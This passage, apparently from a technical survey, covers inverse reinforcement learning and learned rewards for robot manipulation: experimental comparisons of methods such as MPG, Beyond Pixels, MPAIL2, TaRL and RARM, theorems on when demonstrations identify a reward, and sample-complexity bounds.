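| PEMIRL | As demonstrations, with practice in their environments | 11.0% |

No earlier method was designed for this combination of data, so Liu and Zhang adapted most of the baselines, and their choices may have affected the scores. They gave GAIL the other tasks as negative examples, although these tasks share useful movements with the target task. Treating them as positive examples did not make GAIL competitive either. They changed DVD's input from videos to states and actions. For PEMIRL, they doubled the width of the networks and balanced the sampling to train them enough on the target task.

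PEMIRL had to spread a fixed training budget over many tasks, and it was the only method that did not start from a cloned policy. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about how well it adapts after sufficient meta-training.

MPG's average lead falls to 24.7 percentage points when it is compared with the best baseline for each task. GoalPro scored 96.0 per cent in the maze, slightly better than MPG's 94.1. MPG scored 57.6 per cent on locking a door and demonstration-conditioned cloning scored 52.0, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for MPG extends almost 32 points either way. The gains are much clearer on opening a drawer and pulling a lever, where MPG succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

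More demonstrations helped MPG on some tasks. Its success rate on door locking rose when Liu and Zhang increased the number from 5 to 25. On button pressing it reached 80 per cent with only 5, while on block stacking and plate sliding it levelled off early. With 200 demonstrations per task, MPG averaged 85 per cent over five tasks and the baselines (behaviour cloning, SQIL and GAIL) averaged 70 per cent. Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage for MPG with that many demonstrations, although SQIL was given an easier version of the tasks in which only the object's position changed. MPG's extra components are useful mainly when the demonstrations leave out most starting situations.

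Much of the benefit came from the demonstrations of related tasks. Without them, MPG did about as well in most environments as an agent that used only the proximity reward. Block stacking improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not when it rose from four to eight.

MPG's reward develops along with the agent's policy and cannot train a new policy from scratch, which the PR2's pouring cost could barely do. Liu and Zhang acknowledge this limitation and say that MPG also needs a lot of practice. MPG's results are strong evidence that a learned reward can help an agent master a task from few demonstrations, at least in simulation, but the reward has no use once the agent has learned the task.

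### A frozen reward in changed scenes

Haldar, Mathur and colleagues had already trained physical robots with a single demonstration and online practice in *Watch and Match* (2022). Their method, ROT, clones the demonstration and then improves the policy with a reward for resembling it. The reward comes from optimal transport, which pairs moments of an attempt with moments of the demonstration to minimize the total mismatch. This reward is easy to compute from one recording, but it also counts resemblance in details that are irrelevant to the task.

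In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu and colleagues tried to remove those details. They learned a reward from five demonstrations of each task and represented it as a short program instead of a neural network. Pretrained vision models find the gripper and the relevant objects in the camera image and track points on them in three dimensions. The language model GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and writes candidate programs that turn the tracked points into an estimate of progress, φ. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers in each program, such as the distance at which the gripper counts as close to the handle. The search favours programs that identify the right stage and whose estimates rise as the demonstrations proceed. It fits the numbers to three demonstrations and uses the other two to check whether a program generalises.

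The robot's reward is then

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

plus a similar bonus for passing milestones, which keeps a late mistake from wiping out the credit for earlier progress. R is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and comes from a separate classifier. Since the rest is potential shaping, the learned program can speed up training without changing the best policy. The demonstrations therefore have less to supply than in guided cost learning, where the learned cost also had to define success.

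Xu and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training. ReWiND is a visual model of task progress, which they trained on a large collection of robot recordings and the same five demonstrations.

| Task | Success signal only | With ReWiND | With the learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
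| Inserting a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

The figure of five demonstrations counts only those used for the reward. The policy also started from demonstrations, five each for the box and peg tasks and 20 for the bulb task.

For the box, the researchers then froze the reward and trained new policies in changed scenes for 30 minutes each. The robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts after they shifted the scene by 5 centimetres in each direction, and in 19 after a shift of 10 centimetres. It succeeded in 15 with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, in 18 with one unfamiliar box and in 17 with another. With ReWiND's reward, it succeeded in 10 attempts after the 5-centimetre shift and 2 with the camera turned, but in none after the 10-centimetre shift or with either unfamiliar box. With the success signal alone, it never succeeded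 in any of the changed scenes.

This is much better evidence of a reusable reward than the almond experiment gave. But the 2016 robot had no separate success signal, and Xu and colleagues tested the changed scenes with only one physical task.

They also replaced the program with a neural network in simulation, keeping the inputs and training objective the same. In successful attempts, the network's estimates followed the passage of time more closely than the program's, with a rank correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.97. But when the test included partial successes and random motion, the network's ranking of the attempts agreed less well with the true ranking, scoring 0.60 compared with the program's 0.80. The five demonstrations were all successful, so a flexible network can fit them with almost any function that increases over time. With the objects in new positions, the program's advantage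 was smaller, at 0.57 compared with 0.52. This only weakly supports the researchers' view that the program's structure is the decisive factor in that setting.

The choice of demonstrations mattered more than that difference. In a simulated lever task, five demonstrations spread over the full range of positions gave a ranking correlation of 0.92 in new positions, while five from an eighth of the range gave 0.17. The method still worked when three of the five demonstrations were clumsy, but the correlation fell to 0.13 when all five were. The number of demonstrations is therefore informative only if their variety and quality are also known.

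### Learning from video while practising

Han and colleagues used far less prior knowledge. Their method, MPAIL2, starts with untrained networks and learns from observations without the demonstrator's actions. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers z and learns a reward for moving from one such list to the next:

maximise E_demo[r(z, z′)] − E_robot[r(z, z′)] − β·GP

Training raises the reward for transitions in the demonstrations and lowers it for those in the robot's stored experience. GP is a penalty that limits how steeply the reward can change. MPAIL2 also learns to predict the next z from the current one and an action. Before each movement, it uses these predictions to compare many action sequences and favours those with the highest expected reward. This brings back the planning step that Deep Maximum Entropy IRL relied on, but the robot now learns its own model of the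 world.

The table gives success rates on physical robots, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Best version without planning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 10 | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing | 10 | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 15 | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

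Unlike MPAIL2, behaviour cloning had access to the demonstrated actions. RLPD, a reinforcement-learning method, had access to both the actions and a reward supplied by the researchers, but it never succeeded within the same amount of practice.

The researchers saved the networks every ten attempts and tested the saved copies afterwards to choose the best version. Anyone who wanted the same performance would have to run such tests too, because the learned reward does not show when to stop training. The final versions clearly beat cloning only on picking up and placing. They matched it on the mug task and did much worse on pushing the block.

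In another experiment, the robot started a task with networks trained on a similar task in the opposite direction. For pushing, the best version took 20 minutes of training instead of 50 and had almost the same success rate, but the final version did worse than training from scratch, at 64 to 80 per cent. For picking up and placing, the best success rate was 94 per cent, compared with 53 per cent from scratch. The experiment shows that earlier training can save time, but it does not test a frozen reward, because all the networks, including the reward, kept learning during the new task.

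MPAIL2 could also learn to push the block from a fixed external camera alone, with a best success rate of 63 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for cloning. The videos showed the robot itself doing the task. Learning from a video of a person would require a reward unaffected by the difference between a hand and a gripper, which was one of the obstacles to learning from pixels in 2016.

### What a camera cannot show

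A camera often cannot show whether a grip is firm or a peg is pressing against the rim of a hole. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) learned a reward from touch sensors on a gripper's two fingers. The sensors record how the contact surface deforms, and a neural network predicts progress through the task from the sequence of readings. The network is trained to output t/T at step t of a successful demonstration lasting T steps, and 0 at every step of a failed one. The researchers also played parts of the successful recordings backwards during training so that the network would lower its estimate when the robot undoes its work.

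For the physical experiments, people operated the robot remotely and recorded 40 successes and 40 failures with the object in one position. Wu and colleagues froze the reward learned from these recordings and used it to score another 180, half of them failures, with the object in other positions. They then trained policies on the scored recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only stored data. The robot did not need to practise, but the total of 260 recordings is far more than the other robot studies used.

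With only a person's labels of success and failure, the policy picked up a cube 37 per cent of the time. Adding the tactile reward raised this to 97 per cent. Success at picking up a peg rose by 45 percentage points, but success at inserting it rose by only 10, even though tasks like insertion motivated the use of touch.

In simulation, touch transferred well to new positions because a grasp produces similar readings wherever the object is. A ReWiND model trained on camera images from several positions gave successful attempts a progress score about 0.5 higher than failed ones in familiar positions, but only 0.1 higher in new ones. In one gear-assembly attempt, the visual estimate of progress stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear, while the tactile estimate kept rising until the task was complete.

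The researchers divide each sequence of readings by its largest value, so the network learns from the pattern of contact instead of the absolute force. If a robot pressed twice as hard throughout, the network would receive the same input. This helps the reward transfer between objects, but it also means the reward cannot capture a demonstrator's preference for holding something gently. That could be a serious omission for a task like the PR2's plate.

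### Does a robot need a learned reward?

Many successful robot policies are trained directly on demonstrations, either by cloning them or by fine-tuning a policy already trained on recordings of many other tasks. If the resulting policy is good enough, inferring a reward only adds a difficult intermediate problem. Some of the evidence above supports this. Demonstration-conditioned cloning had the best average among the methods Liu and Zhang compared with MPG. They take this as a sign that a reliable reward is harder to learn than a policy when demonstrations are scarce. Cloning also pushed the block 94 per cent of the time in the experiments by Han and colleagues.

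A robot can generalise from one demonstration without a reward. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) represents a task as a sequence of four kinds of physical constraint: sliding along a surface, moving along a line, turning around an axis, or moving freely. The robot repeats the demonstration with small exploratory motions to find out which constraint applies at each stage. A person corrects it when it fails, and each correction becomes a new part of the policy. To open a door, the robot turns the handle until the door can move, whatever angle the demonstrator used. Li and Brock report success rates above 90 per cent on seven physical tasks, including locks, drawers and furniture assembly. The constraints serve the same purpose as hand-chosen features in early IRL, and the method depends on the task fitting them.

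The main argument for learning a reward is that it lets a robot correct itself through practice. In experiments by Han and colleagues, when the cloned policy missed an object, it tended to continue the motion with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 made the same mistake at first, but after about ten minutes of practice it had learned to try the grasp again. Nobody had demonstrated this recovery or hand-coded a reward for it.

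In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of practice with π0, a large pretrained robot policy. They improved π0 by learning to choose the random noise from which it generates its actions. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded before practice and after 90 practice attempts with each reward. RoboMeter is a general-purpose model of task progress trained on large robot datasets, and RARM is the researchers' own reward.

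| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Practice helped on every task, though not always because of a learned reward. With only a simple success signal, practice more than doubled the score for the drawer and quadrupled it for the eraser. The learned reward helped most with folding clothes, where the robot almost never completed all three stages by chance and so had few successes to learn from. RARM could reward a partial fold, but this took time to help, and after 30 practice attempts the robot still succeeded only 4 times in 30.

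The results support using learned rewards for long tasks in which success is initially rare. They do not show whether practice works better than more demonstrations, because Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with π0 trained for the same time on additional demonstrations.

### What a pretrained reward leaves for the demonstration to supply

RARM needs only one demonstration of each new task because it has already learned to compare short video clips. Yang and colleagues trained it on ordinary videos to match clips from the same moment of an event and reject clips that came from other moments, ran backwards or showed something else. For a new task, RARM compares the robot's last few camera frames with every part of the demonstration. If the best match is 60 per cent of the way through, RARM estimates that the task is 60 per cent complete. The robot earns a reward of 1 when this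 estimate reaches a new maximum and the match is strong enough to trust.

The pretrained network therefore recognises events, and the demonstration shows their order. In *Beyond Pixels*, the language model also provides the stages of a task and how the objects should move relative to each other. Guided cost learning had to get all of this from the demonstrations, the robot's trials and the structure of the cost. Pretraining can reduce the demonstrations needed for a new task to one, but the total data used may be much larger. Xu and colleagues cite one progress model that used more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

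Matching clips also avoids a weakness of rewards that compare whole trajectories, as ROT's does. Yang and colleagues suggest that such rewards work poorly when the robot moves at a different speed, pauses or has to correct a mistake. In simulated household tasks, agents trained with RARM succeeded in 95.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 22.6 per cent for agents trained with TemporalOT, another optimal-transport reward. When the researchers pushed the arm 20 centimetres off course during an attempt, RARM's agents still succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time.

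A progress model only puts the moments of the demonstration in order. Unlike a maximum-entropy reward, its estimate does not depend on what else the demonstrator could have done, so an unnecessary detour counts as progress too.

Such models also assume that a task moves steadily forward, much like the regularisers in guided cost learning. RARM can confuse the repeated stages of a cyclic task because they look alike. In *Beyond Pixels*, the reward is negative when the robot withdraws a jammed peg to try again. The robot recovers the lost reward when it pushes the peg in properly, so withdrawing can still be the best choice, but the immediate penalty makes this strategy harder to discover.

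### How a policy exploits a fixed reward

A frozen reward can be wrong about situations missing from its training data, and training a policy to maximise that reward can steer the policy toward those situations. Suppose a progress model mistakenly scores a half-folded shirt at 0.9. If the robot receives this score as a reward at every step, it can reach the half-folded state in 10 steps and stay there for another 90, collecting a reward of 81 while it waits. A robot that folds the shirt properly over 100 steps, with its score rising steadily from 0.01 to 1, collects 50.5.

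Rewarding only increases in the score removes the incentive to wait. But the half-finished fold still earns 0.9 in total and the complete one earns 1, so the robot gains little by finishing. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem with a separate signal for success. TaRL also has such a signal, but it adds its progress estimate at every step, so the incentive to wait remains. In the physical experiments, offline training probably limited the danger because the policy could not explore to find new high-scoring states.

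RARM withholds the reward when it cannot find a good match with the demonstration. In a cloth-folding example, it gave a failed attempt half as much reward as a successful one, while four other progress models gave the failure between 82 and 97 per cent as much. When Yang and colleagues removed RARM's confidence check, it gave the failed attempt 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. Over-rewarding failures may explain why RoboMeter's detailed feedback led to worse results than a plain success signal when the robot had to pass an object between its arms.

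Liu and Zhang likewise attribute DVD's low average of 14.6 per cent to policies that exploited its frozen discriminator. MPG and MPAIL2, like guided cost learning, can correct errors in the reward during practice, but this also makes the reward depend on the agent's own history. A frozen reward can train a new policy in a new scene, as it did with the unfamiliar boxes, but it needs some other protection against errors that the new policy will exploit.

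## What demonstrations leave undetermined about a reward

A policy can exploit a frozen reward only where the reward is wrong. Some errors would remain with any amount of data, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Others arise because a handful of demonstrations covers only a few of the situations the expert could have faced, and demonstrations of the missing situations would correct them.

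### Any value function gives a reward that fits

Suppose an expert follows the causal maximum-entropy model exactly, and an observer has watched long enough to know the probability that the expert takes each action in each state. The observer also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out which rewards are consistent with this information.

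They include a constant λ for how random the expert is, so the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives λ log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s), or

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

The observations fix the first term on the right but not the values V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can take the place of V, and that an expert with the resulting reward would behave exactly as observed. To see why, add γ·E[v(s′)] to this reward, which leaves λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The value of the state is then

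λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s)) / λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the action probabilities add up to 1. The function v therefore satisfies the equation that defines the expert's values, and with γ below 1 only one function can.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the n missing numbers are the values of the states.

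For example, suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with a green button and a red button. From either room, green leads to room B and red leads to room A. The expert presses green 80 per cent of the time in both rooms. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5.

If v is zero in both rooms, the reward is −0.22 for pressing green and −1.61 for pressing red in either room. This expert likes pressing green. If v is 0 in room A and 2.77 in room B, the reward for pressing either button is −1.61 in room A and 1.16 in room B. This expert likes room B and doesn't care about colours. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so no number of recorded presses can distinguish them. But if someone swaps the wires, the expert who likes green still presses green 80 per cent of the time and spends most of their time in room A, while the expert who likes room B switches to red.

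The two rewards differ by potential shaping that averages the next state's potential over the original transition probabilities, so the added terms cancel only while those probabilities stay the same. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ. Otherwise the size of the reward is also uncertain, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on this ambiguity to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the reward can also take any value at points the expert has zero probability of reaching.

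### When a second environment settles the reward

Watching the same expert after the wires have been swapped would settle the matter, since one reward predicts mostly green and the other mostly red. Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this. Each environment leaves one value function free, but both must lead to the same reward. The observer can therefore still be wrong only if there are two functions w and u, neither of them constant, for which

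w(s) − γ₁·E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂·E₂[u(s′)]

in every state and for every action, where the subscripts mark the two environments. If no such pair exists, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. The condition consists of n × k equations in only 2n unknowns, so it usually holds when the actions have varied effects.

The environments may also differ only in the discount factor. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, making the expert more patient, an expert who likes room B now presses green 92 per cent of the time, because future visits to the room count for more, while one who likes the green button still presses it 80 per cent of the time. This method is harder to use with people, since an observer would need to know how patient each person is and that they share the same reward.

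The differences also have to be large enough to measure. If γ rises only to 0.51, the expert who likes room B presses green 80.4 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from 80 per cent with reasonable confidence would take more than 30,000 presses, compared with about 40 for the larger change. Cao and colleagues similarly point out that when the linear equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

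An assumption about the reward can replace the second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review connecting IRL with economists' models of choices over time, describes one such condition from van der Laan and colleagues. If a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state, this gives one extra equation per state, enough to solve for the values. For example, an economist might assume that doing nothing always has a reward of zero.

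If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. In the button example, assuming that red always earns zero makes v the same in both rooms, so green earns 1.39. The observer concludes that the expert likes the green button, even if the expert likes room B instead.

### What one environment can reveal

The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns tasks without a fixed end. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks that end after a known number of steps, with the same reward function throughout. An expert's behaviour then changes as the end approaches, which provides information about the reward much as changing the discount factor does. At the last press, the expert who likes room B has no reason to prefer either button and presses green half the time, while the expert who likes green still presses it 80 per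 cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues call a reward weakly identifiable if the demonstrations determine each trajectory's total reward up to a constant for each starting state, and strongly identifiable if they determine the reward of each state-action pair up to a single constant. When actions have deterministic results and the task has one starting state, the reward is always weakly identifiable under the maximum-entropy model. The probability of a trajectory is exp(total reward)/Z, so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities determines the difference between their total rewards.

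Recovering individual rewards from trajectory totals means solving a system of linear equations, one for each possible trajectory. This works if the trajectories are varied enough. Kim and colleagues show that, when every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, some horizon gives enough variety exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single action that leaves the agent where it is satisfies this condition, because it creates a loop of length 1. The algorithm in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* checks the condition in time proportional to the number of connections between state-action pairs.

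Their practical example is a neuroscientist who wants to infer how much mice value cheese, scents and avoiding traps. The maze should let the mouse stay still. The theorem also requires the mouse to plan for an ending that the neuroscientist knows, which is harder to arrange.

Random transitions can remove all information about the reward from demonstrations. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. No action makes that state more likely, so the expert acts at random, as they would if all rewards were equal. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random outcomes, but their extension requires as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

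They also examined rewards that depend only on the state, which adversarial IRL learns for transfer. Such a reward may not exist for a given policy. If the expert pressed green 80 per cent of the time in room A but 60 per cent in room B, no state-only reward could explain the difference, because each button leads to the same place from both rooms. A researcher who assumes a state-only reward can therefore sometimes discover that the assumption is wrong.

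### Which ambiguities matter for which use

An observer who only wants a robot to press the right button in the original rooms does not need to know why the expert pressed it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether data are sufficient for an intended use. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result in that use.

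Demonstrations from a maximum-entropy expert are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the demonstrations have the same optimal policies there. A perfect expert leaves more ambiguity, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much. A maximum-entropy expert's occasional mistakes show how much better the best action is, since mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

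Demonstrations do not determine the reward well enough to use it when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the state that an action leads to, which introduces another ambiguity. Suppose a robot's grip holds half the time and slips half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 11 for holding and −9 for slipping, so the expert behaves the same under both. A gripper that never slips would earn 1 under the first reward and 11 under the second.

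Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, the learned reward's average under the new dynamics could be any number. Their proof relies on the reward depending on the next state. Making the reward depend only on the current state and action removes the gripper ambiguity, but v can still be chosen freely, as in the example of the rewired buttons.

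Other kinds of data leave less of the reward undetermined. If a person compares short pieces of behaviour and makes mistakes that follow the same exponential rule, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. This result depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source's information includes the other's. But within a single environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar parts of the reward undetermined, so the researchers too suggest collecting data from several environments.

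### Slow or low?

All these results assume unlimited data. With few demonstrations, rewards can also look equivalent merely because the situations that would separate them are missing.

Suppose people demonstrate placing a plate in a rack five times, and the slot is always 10 centimetres above the table. In the last two seconds of each demonstration (40 steps at the PR2's rate of 20 per second), the plate is slow and low, meaning within 15 centimetres of the table. The only alternative the robot considers is a quick swing from above, in which the plate is neither slow nor low.

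One possible reward gives 0.1 for every slow step near the slot, and another gives 0.1 for every low step. Under both, the demonstrated motion earns 4 and the swing earns 0, so the maximum-entropy model gives the demonstrated motion a probability of 98.2 per cent. The two rewards fit equally well because speed and height always change together here. If a slow approach from above had also been possible and the demonstrators had not used it, that would have been evidence that they cared about height.

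Now someone raises the slot to 40 centimetres. The robot can lift the plate early and move it slowly into the slot, so that all 40 steps are slow and none are low. Or it can move the plate slowly near the table for 35 steps, then jerk it up to the slot in the last five.

| Reward per step | Lift early and glide in | Stay low and jerk up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for slow | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 for low | 0 | 3.5 |
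| 0.05 for each | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The robot glides in if it is rewarded for slowness, but rewarding it for lowness produces a jerk that could crack the plate. Any split of the 0.1 between the two features fits the demonstrations equally well, but the robot glides in only if more than seven-eighths of it goes to slowness. A penalty on squared weights is smallest for an equal split, which produces the jerk. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every split.

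A neural network can represent many more rewards that fit the demonstrations than a weighted sum can. The demonstrations fix only the difference in reward between steps that are both slow and low and steps that are neither. With a weighted sum, the rewards for slow-but-high steps and fast-but-low steps must add up to that difference, which leaves one free number. With a network, those two rewards can vary independently. The network could penalise slow steps above 15 centimetres, or reward them ten times as much as any step in the demonstrations. If its inputs are exact positions and speeds, it can also give a different reward at every height.

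The initial weights, the structure of the network and the regularisers largely determine which of these rewards training produces. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that when a learned reward is transferred to an environment with very different reachable states, the reward there depends mostly on the assumptions built into the learning method.

Testing on the original rack can't reveal the problem. A held-back demonstration would again be slow and low, so every split would give it the same probability. A new policy trained on any of the splits would put the plate in the slot without breaking it, but even a 100 per cent success rate wouldn't show how the policy would perform on the raised rack. The test has to include a scene in which speed and height don't vary together.

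The slot-relative inputs used on the actual PR2 avoid this conflict because the researchers assumed that height above the table is irrelevant. That assumption is sensible for a plate, but it didn't come from the demonstrations.

### How many samples are enough?

Theorists have calculated how much data IRL needs in small worlds with countable states, but many of their results measure data in units other than demonstrations. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) counts queries. In each query, the algorithm picks any state, action and time step, and receives a next state and an action that the expert would take in the chosen state. Learning this way is easier than learning from recordings, because a real demonstrator usually can't jump to an arbitrary state on request.

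The aim is also different from that of most IRL methods. Instead of choosing one reward, the algorithm estimates the feasible set, which contains every reward that would make the expert's policy optimal. The estimate is accurate to within ε if each reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in any state, and vice versa. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to

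(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, and δ the allowed probability of failure. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the task, H³ becomes H². Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state, action and time step equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this bound.

With the theorem's constants, a grid of 25 states with four actions, 20 steps and unchanging dynamics can require at least 52,600 queries on average for an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1/32. Rewards range from −1 to 1. Doubling the number of states raises the requirement to about 183,000, and doubling the number of steps instead quadruples the original figure. The main theorem assumes the algorithm already knows the expert's policy, so these queries are needed only to learn the dynamics. An appendix covers the case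 where the policy is unknown.

Earlier studies differ in how they measure data and what they try to recover. Komanduru and Honorio studied how many trajectories an algorithm needs to pick the right reward from a finite list in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A 2021 paper by Metelli and others bounded the number of queries needed to estimate the feasible set under a less demanding measure of accuracy. Lindner and colleagues used a similar measure in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but their algorithm, AceIRL, has to reach each state by acting in the environment.

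*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the number of complete demonstrations needed to see every state that the expert ever visits. If the rarest of these states appears in a fraction p of demonstrations, the probability that N demonstrations all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Summing this probability over all the visited states gives the bound in the last row of the table.

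| Result | What it counts | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Trajectories | At least S log S |
| Metelli and others, 2021 | Queries | At most SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors |
| *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Samples from acting in the environment | At most H⁵SA / ε², up to logarithmic factors |
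| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Queries | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε², as both a lower and an upper bound, up to logarithmic factors |
| *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* | Demonstrations | log(number of visited states / δ) / p is enough |

If the expert visits 50 states and the rarest appears in one in a hundred demonstrations, the last bound implies that about 690 demonstrations are enough to see every state with 95 per cent confidence. With five demonstrations, there is a 59 per cent chance of missing a state that appears in one in ten.

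Observing an expert once in a state is enough to learn how they act there only if they never make mistakes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier theory assumed such an expert. When the expert can make mistakes, one observation doesn't show how often they choose each action. For example, seeing someone press a green button once doesn't show whether they choose it 80 per cent of the time or 55 per cent.

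Some questions may be impossible to answer from fixed recordings at any accuracy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work that therefore estimates two other sets, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it. For a closely related target, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports a bound of order H⁴S²C/ε², where C is larger when the recordings cover the relevant behaviour poorly.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state helps it transfer but can make it harder to estimate. Suppose an expert chooses an action that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and to state Y otherwise, over one that leads to each with probability 0.5. Under a state-only reward, the expert must like X at least as much as Y. If the observer estimates the first probability as 0.499, the same choice implies the opposite preference. Metelli and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that a tiny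 error in the estimated dynamics can drastically change the set of possible state-only rewards.

These bounds give little guidance for neural networks. A coarsely divided robot arm has 10¹⁴ states, so even a bound proportional to S would require far more data than any feasible experiment could collect. Yet a robot trained with guided cost learning learned to place a plate from 20 demonstrations. This was possible because a network generalizes across similar states, whereas the tabular analysis assumes that each state is learned separately. Abbeel and Ng's bound similarly doesn't depend on the number of states, because it relies on features that states share.

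The bounds do not show whether a network's assumptions about similarity are correct. If those assumptions are wrong, a small number of demonstrations does not protect against the error. The bounds also cover the worst case and the whole feasible set, while a robot uses a single reward. Metelli and colleagues list the connection between the two as an open question.

### Choosing what to demonstrate

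A sixth demonstration on the low rack would not help with the plate problem, but one on the raised rack could nearly solve it. Villin and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the environment for a demonstration. For each available environment, it estimates how much the expert's choice of action affects the totals of the reward's features. An environment is informative about a combination of features if different actions lead to clearly different totals for that combination.

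In the plate example, the relevant combination is the number of slow steps minus the number of low steps. This difference is 0 for both the demonstrated motion and the swing on the low rack. On the raised rack, it is 40 for the glide and 0 for the jerk, so the expert's choice there would be informative.

Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of the candidate environments shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of candidates, and they extend the guarantee to some environments outside the set. Their selection step takes little computation because it reuses policies the IRL algorithm has already computed. An earlier method by Buening and colleagues had to solve new reinforcement-learning problems for every candidate, and more of them in each round. The guarantee applies only to rewards that are linear in known features, so it does not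 cover a network that might have learned the wrong features.

A learned reward can transfer to a new environment even when the demonstrations do not fully identify it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that this holds if the transition matrices of the demonstrated environments are linearly independent. The remaining ambiguity then does not affect the behaviour.

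If only one environment is available, the algorithm can still choose what data to collect. AceIRL explores the states where its reward estimate is least certain, and Lindner and colleagues found that this worked much better in simulations than simpler exploration. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes other methods, which generate a trajectory and ask the expert what they would have done along it, or ask which of two trajectories the expert prefers. A comparison usually provides less information than a demonstration but is easier to give when the task is hard to perform. For example, a person could compare videos of the glide and the jerk without being able to guide a heavy robot arm through either.

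Researchers can also add assumptions instead of data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with two priors for rewards that can vary over time. One is that the reward changes only rarely, and the other is that it is a weighted sum of a few feature functions. The first would be wrong for someone whose priorities shift gradually during the task.

### Keeping more than one reward

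Most methods in the earlier sections return a single reward, which hides how many others would have fitted. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for each candidate. It starts from a prior P(R), and the demonstrations D update it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The likelihood P(D | R) comes from a model of how the expert chooses actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes the expert is exponentially less likely to choose an action the worse it is under R.

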